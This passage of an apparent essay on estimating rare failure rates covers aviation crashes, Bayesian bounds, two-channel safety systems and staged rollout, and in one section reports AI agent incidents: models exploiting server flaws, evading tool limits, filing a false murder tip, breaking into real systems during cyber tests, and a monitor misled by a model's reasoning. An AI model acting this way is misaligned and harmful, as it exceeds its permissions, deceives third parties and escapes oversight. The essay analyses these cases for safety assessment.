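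Bad sensor readings may well have set off MCAS less often than the limit of once per 100,000 flight hours. By the second crash, the 737 MAX fleet had probably flown more than a million hours, and investigators knew of two airplanes on which this had happened. Boeing had been wrong about what would happen after a bad reading set off MCAS, and counting sensor failures could not have corrected that mistake.

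The FAA revised its estimate after the first crash. An internal analysis from December 2018, which a US House of Representatives committee published a year later, predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency had already warned pilots, and the analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would now respond correctly. The FAA let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

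The second crash came 19 weeks after the first. If the 15 crashes the FAA had estimated were spread evenly over the fleet's years of service, the chance of another crash in that time among the 300 or so airplanes then flying was only about 1%. The Ethiopian crew were also the first known to have faced the fault since the warning, and the analysis had put such a crew's chance of failing at 1%. The estimate of 15 crashes was almost certainly much too low.

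The second crash also made the crash count alone much more informative. Large airliners then averaged roughly one fatal accident per 3 million flights. One crash in about 200,000 flights gives a 95% lower limit of around 1 in 4 million, so the MAX could still have been as safe as other airliners but unlucky. Two crashes in about 500,000 flights raise the limit to 1 in 1.4 million, which rules that out at the 95% confidence level. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, citing evidence from the site and satellite data that suggested a common cause.

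### Unintended actions by AI agents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites and servers. The models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

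In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

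The safeguard here was a list of instructions. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, type in personal details, buy anything or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A test that checked only for the forbidden actions could have recorded a false murder tip as a success. As with the cracked turbine blades, a bound based on such a test would apply to the rate of forbidden actions but not to the rate of false tips.

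Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Such a delay also weakens the bound on a failure rate. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 real tasks at a steady pace over 90 days and no one has found a failure. If failures take 72 days to discover, only those in the 600 tasks from the first 18 days would have been found by now. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000.

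The report can't be used to estimate how often Claude does such things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations and says that its new monitoring tools would have blocked every case in the report. That is a good result, but known failures are the easiest to build a monitor for.

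A later report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), does include the number of runs. It covers 43 runs in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36% if the runs are treated as independent. But AISI had turned on internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards for a hacking exercise, so the rate does not describe ordinary use.

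Choosing the right denominator for a failure rate can be difficult, even when the number of transcripts is known. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which would make the rate 1 in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is 1 in 69 million, about 3,000 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. Most of the extra transcripts came from other kinds of work, where a break-in was much less likely. The relevant denominator is the number of hacking exercises that accidentally had internet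 access, which neither search total provides.

The searches could also have missed incidents. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the known cases, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness from a model's written reasoning. The monitor missed the most serious case because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. If the searches can be misled in the same way, finding no further incidents in 481 million transcripts is weaker evidence than it seems.

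### What one case can establish

A single accident refutes a claim that the failure can't happen. A good inquiry also identifies the assumption that failed, so engineers can fix the fault and look for the same assumption elsewhere. The Ariane investigators were sure of the cause after one explosion because they recovered both inertial reference units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation.

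The rate of a particular accident is the chance that the dangerous conditions arise, multiplied by the chance that the system fails in those conditions. An inquiry can sometimes help estimate the second number. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 break-in and found that the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

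A 30% failure rate would mean 3 such failures per million tasks if one task in 100,000 recreated those conditions, and 300 if one in 1,000 did. The incident doesn't show which frequency is closer to the truth. Anthropic is also cautious about the 30%, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

An inquiry's explanation can be wrong. In July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts with changes to the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have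 made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

Re-running an accident also helps correct for hindsight bias, which makes whatever happened look inevitable. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Air accident investigators can rebuild a flight in a simulator, but they can't test the same crew again without their memory of the accident.

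### The accidents that did not happen

Investigators study systems that failed, and this distorts any rate calculated from their reports. Suppose 1,000 different systems each have a true accident rate of 1 in 10,000 uses, and each has had 100 uses. About ten of them will have had an accident. For each of those ten, investigators will find one accident in 100 uses or fewer, which suggests a rate at least 100 times too high. The assurances for the other 990 systems were just as good or bad, but investigators don't examine them because those systems had no accidents.

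Collecting more cases does not remove the distortion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference reflects how much each company publishes more than how badly its agents behave. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 instances of cheating.

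METR notes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in the catalogue, since no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. But an agent that did so would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

Leaving out the successes can also hide the cause of a failure. Before Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C), colder than any flight before it, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage. They saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among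 the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

Systems that never fail may have the same kinds of weakness as those that do, but in hindsight it is easy to blame whatever weakness preceded an accident. The Ariane inquiry acknowledges that reviewers on such a programme successfully deal with thousands of potential failures, and that this one was not easy to detect. Feynman allowed for the problem by also examining parts of the shuttle that had worked. The main engines had performed perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet he found the same gradual loosening of standards there as in the boosters. He found the checking of the flight software excellent.

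## Adding evidence from design, proof and prior belief

Suppose an agent fails either once in a million tasks or once in a billion. A test of 3,000 tasks with no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.003 to 1. In general, a test of *n* tasks with no failures barely distinguishes between two rates that are both far below 3/*n*. Anyone who claims such a rate needs a reason from outside the test, such as the system's design or a proof about its software.

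### A weak prior and a strong one

Bayes' rule shows how much of a final belief comes from the test. It multiplies the odds before the test by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(clean test if the agent is good) / P(clean test if the agent is bad)

Suppose a good agent fails on 1 task in a million. One assessor knows little about the agent and gives it a 10% chance of being good. Another has studied its design and gives it a 99% chance. The effect of 3,000 clean tasks on these beliefs depends on how often a bad agent would fail:

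| Failure rate of a bad agent | Likelihood ratio | The 10% becomes | The 99% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 69% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.35 | 13% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.03 | 10.2% | 99.03% |

In the first row, the test is useful, especially to the first assessor. In the last row, it hardly changes either assessor's confidence. The second assessor ends up above 99% only because that assessor started there. When a claim concerns a very low rate, a buyer should look harder at the reasons for the initial 99% confidence than at the test.

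### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

A full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one in that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao used for correlated tests, needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate meets a target. It then uses the prior consistent with that belief that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

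Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question about how far self-driving cars must drive without a death to match human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In their example, the developer aims to make the car 100 times safer than that. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, perhaps because a simple, separate safety system can stop the car.

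The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because an even safer car would be likelier to pass the test. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during testing. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are then

9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)*n*)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. Other starting beliefs give different answers:

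| Confidence beforehand that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Classical calculation, with no prior | 275 million |

The strong prior gives a figure three quarters lower than the classical one, and the weak prior gives a higher one. The comparison is loose because only the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular car.

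However many miles the car drives, the method never supports a claim stricter than the developer's goal. The assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate meets the goal but doesn't specify how that probability is spread over the rates that meet it, so the worst-case prior can always put all of that 90% exactly at the goal.

A single death changes the result drastically. By the same formula, an assessor who started at 90% would then need about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the classical method. The stated belief does not rule out that a car that meets its goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so in the worst case the death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal.

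Software updates can require more miles too. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and the company releases a new version. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the original version did. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the assessor has to find a new worst-case prior for each question, because the most pessimistic prior for one question can be optimistic for another.

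### The probability of perfection

Code reviews and careful development can remove faults, but they don't produce a failure rate. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice is evidence that software has no faults at all, not direct evidence that its failure rate is below a particular number. Engineers call the chance that a program has no faults its probability of perfection. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), Zhao defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Sufficiently simple software can be perfect in this sense, but nobody can be certain that it is.

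The probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, sets a minimum on its chance of running without a failure, however much it is used. A payment-checking program with a 90% probability of being perfect has at least a 90% chance of handling 10 million payments without a failure, and the same minimum holds for 10 billion. If a program instead has a failure rate of exactly 1 in a million payments, its chance of handling 10 million without a failure is about 1 in 22,000.

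The 90% covers only faults in the design. A worn-out part or a power cut can still stop a perfect program. If the program does have a fault, the 90% puts no limit on how often it fails.

The argument also needs a system simple enough for someone to believe it has no safety-relevant faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, don't expect anyone to have much confidence of this for a self-driving car sold to ordinary consumers. Such confidence seems even less likely for a large language model.

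### One complex channel and one simple one

A complex system can still benefit from a simple part that may be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the system's two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly be called fault-free. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and it does not depend on software.

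Engineers usually can't multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby multiply two different kinds of probability. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Then

P(both channels fail on a random demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

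Both channels fail on the same demand only if the complex one fails and the simple one has a fault. Whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on the demand. If the assessor knows *p*A and *p*B, a failure of the complex channel on one demand is therefore no evidence about whether the simple channel is perfect. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

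In practice, assessors don't know the two probabilities, and their doubts about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, for example, they may start to wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability *C* that one shared cause defeats both channels:

*C* + *p*A × *p*B

If *p*A is 1 in 1,000, *p*B is 1 in 100 and *C* is 1 in 100,000, the total is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

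Apart from shared causes, the chance of any failure is at most 1% however much the system is used, because there is a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect and never fails. If the 1 in 100,000 from the product were an ordinary failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands would be about 10%.

Assessors who have confidence bounds instead of averages can use Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*B is below 1 in 10,000 can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

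A shared cause can get past a monitor, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge, but the one that took charge could not send its commands. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

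Littlewood and Rushby trace both the pumping failure and the missing warning to one mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy. They recommend that a monitor check the safety goal itself, such as whether each tank has enough fuel, because mistakes are often in the requirements for individual components.

### What a proof leaves out

The strongest evidence for perfection is a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification on every possible input. No amount of sampling can show this. But a proof doesn't show that the specification is right. Even if engineers had proved that Ariane 5's inertial units met their specification, they could still have lost the rocket, because the specification left out the rocket's trajectory and required the units to shut down after an error.

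A proof also depends on its model of the computer. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a standard Java routine for searching sorted lists that contained a bug for nine years, even though the programmer Jon Bentley had published a proof of the algorithm in a well-known textbook. The proof treated whole numbers as unlimited, but on a real computer the sum of two large ones can overflow and come out negative, which happened only with very large lists.

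Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly put the probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for a simple, thoroughly verified channel. These figures are expert judgements, and the obvious way to check them would be with data on how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects such data.

For a few very small programs, testers can try every input instead. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system that could do this within a day for a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which have about 134 million combinations. If the program passes them all, testers don't need the rule of three to bound its failure rate, though the specification and the program that checks the answers could still be wrong.

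### Hard limits on the damage

Nobody can formally specify every serious harm an AI agent might cause, but a limit such as "never pay more than $10,000" is easy to specify. A small program outside the agent that enforces this limit would serve as the simple channel.

Suppose an assessor gives this program a 1% chance of having a fault. If every payment has to pass through it and the agent can't change it, the chance that the agent ever makes an oversized payment is at most 1%, however many tasks it runs. The assessor doesn't need to estimate how often the agent tries to make one. To get the same 1% bound for 10 million tasks by testing the agent alone, at 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 3 billion tasks without seeing an oversized payment.

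A physical or financial limit can be simpler still. An agent with a prepaid account of $50,000 and no credit can't spend more than that, even if the program that checks its payments is faulty.

Monitors that have to recognise danger are harder to trust than limits that compare two numbers. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that road hazards can be hard to detect and resolve, and that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular car it monitors. A monitor that reads an agent's plans and looks for harmful intentions has the same difficulty, so it is unlikely to be perfect.

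### Extending use in stages

Developers often release a new system on a small scale and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how fast developers can expand its use. They start with an assessor's probability that the system has no dangerous fault, then make the most pessimistic assumption about how the remaining probability is spread over possible failure rates.

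With a 90% prior, a period of safe operation justifies about 94% confidence in another period five times as long. In the worst case, a faulty system has a failure rate that gives it a 70% chance of surviving the first period but only a 12% chance of surviving both. The chance of an accident in the second period is then

0.1 × (0.70 − 0.12) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.70) = 6%

Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knew nothing beforehand, had only 50% confidence that the system would run without failure for a second period as long as the first. An observer who was already 90% sure that the system was perfect would have at least 97% confidence, and the difference comes entirely from that prior belief.

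Bishop and his co-authors also work out the prior that an assessor needs for 95% confidence in a given extension:

| Length of the next period, compared with safe operation so far | Probability of perfection needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| A fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

The safe record adds useful confidence for modest extensions, but for an extension of 100 times, the assessor needs to start with almost 95% confidence, so the record adds very little.

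Past safe operation justifies a given level of confidence for a shorter period if the fleet is growing. In one example, with a prior of 92%, five vehicles operate safely for two years, which justifies 95% confidence in another ten years of safe operation with the same five. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period shrinks to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period is more than 15 months.

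Starting small works well when the developer can survive the first accident and learn from it. A faulty delivery robot may damage a few parcels, and the company can then withdraw the other robots and repair the fault. These steps come too late if the first failure is irreversible. An agent that causes a disaster once in a million tasks will on average cause the first one around the millionth task, whether reaching it takes a week or ten years.

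Stages can still help if a disaster during small-scale use would do less harm, or if warnings would come first. Bishop and his co-authors say that a safety assessor would ideally count potential accidents as well as real ones, such as any time a vehicle leaves its safe operating limits. But some disasters have no near misses, and some faults appear only when a system is in wide use. The acceptable risk also depends on how much harm an accident could do. A 5% chance of an accident may be tolerable for a delivery robot, but not for a machine that could kill thousands.

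### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All these arguments can contain mistakes, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the reported risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a report of a one-in-a-billion risk gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

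Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Making the original calculation more precise would not help, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

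Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the reported limit on the risk.

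The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody could have observed anything else. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the safety case's conclusion seems to have been right.

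That result depends on the weakest number in the calculation, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. When a safety argument fails, the reader should go back to the probability that seemed right without it. If that was 1 in 1,000, the risk rises a thousandfold, as in the example. If it was 1 in 10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw adds only one in 10 billion, and the reported one in a billion hardly changes. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate, but they say that anyone who assumes a low value has to argue for it, and the safety reports had not done so.

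The possibility of an unknown flaw raises the estimate of a very small risk on average. The flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it can rise by far more.

Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments reduce the doubt, in reply to the objection that it never goes away because any new argument could also be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. A later report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three lines of argument, with the second and third guarding against flaws in the earlier ones. As with backup software, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the arguments don't share a mistaken assumption.

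Safety engineers have reached much the same conclusion. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a claim of one failure in a billion uses that has a 99% chance of being true. If the claim is false, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Because of that 1% chance, the overall probability of failure on the next use could be as high as 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Claiming one failure in a trillion uses instead would barely change this probability unless confidence in the claim also rose.

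For the same reason, an expert who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 may not be justified in assuming even a much weaker 1 in 1,000, though this is a common shortcut. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, shows that if nothing limits how high the rate could be in the other 1% of cases, the worst-case probability of failure on the next use is about 1 in 100. To justify 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be more than 99.9% confident.

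Strigini (2025) suggests looking for backup claims that would hold even if the main one failed. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a rate of 1 in 10 million, and fears a rate of 1 in 100 otherwise. The overall probability of failure is about 1 in 1,000. Suppose separate evidence also justifies 95% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong. The overall probability then falls to about 1 in 17,000. Engineers may already have this evidence but leave it out of the safety case because the main claim seems to make it unnecessary.

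### Whether to use numbers at all

Some engineers think nobody should assign probabilities to design faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, these engineers believe the numbers are impossible to establish, waste resources and tempt people to deceive themselves, and they would prefer better development practices. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion and conclude that aviation was right to certify software without trying to demonstrate one.

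Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. To decide which practices are better, engineers have to ask which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They think it is useful to learn from the calculation that there is little reason to be confident in a system before its release. They also reject the idea, often attributed to them, that no one can ever support a claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers have moved it since their first paper.

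Ashmore uses a simple example to show how engineers can misdirect their effort when they leave out a realistic failure rate for software. A program and a mechanical part back each other up. The mechanical part fails at a rate of 1 in 100, and a third component, which has no backup, fails at 1 in 100,000. If engineers give the program an absurdly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, as Ashmore says is common, they will spend their effort on the third component. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the program, it and the mechanical part may fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000 even if they fail independently, so the engineers should start with that pair. Ashmore agrees that measuring software reliability is impractical for many systems.

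The critics are right that a target can be too strict for any possible evidence to support. Littlewood and Strigini note that Sizewell B's protection system needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, and that the proposed British version of a newer reactor, the EPR, required one in a billion. They found that the ability to check such claims had not improved to match. The newer target is 10,000 times lower than the smallest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults.

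Sizewell B's history shows a better use of numbers. The plant's original safety case required its primary, software-based channel to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Reviewers then re-examined the whole plant's safety case and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simple secondary channel. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported it with high confidence.
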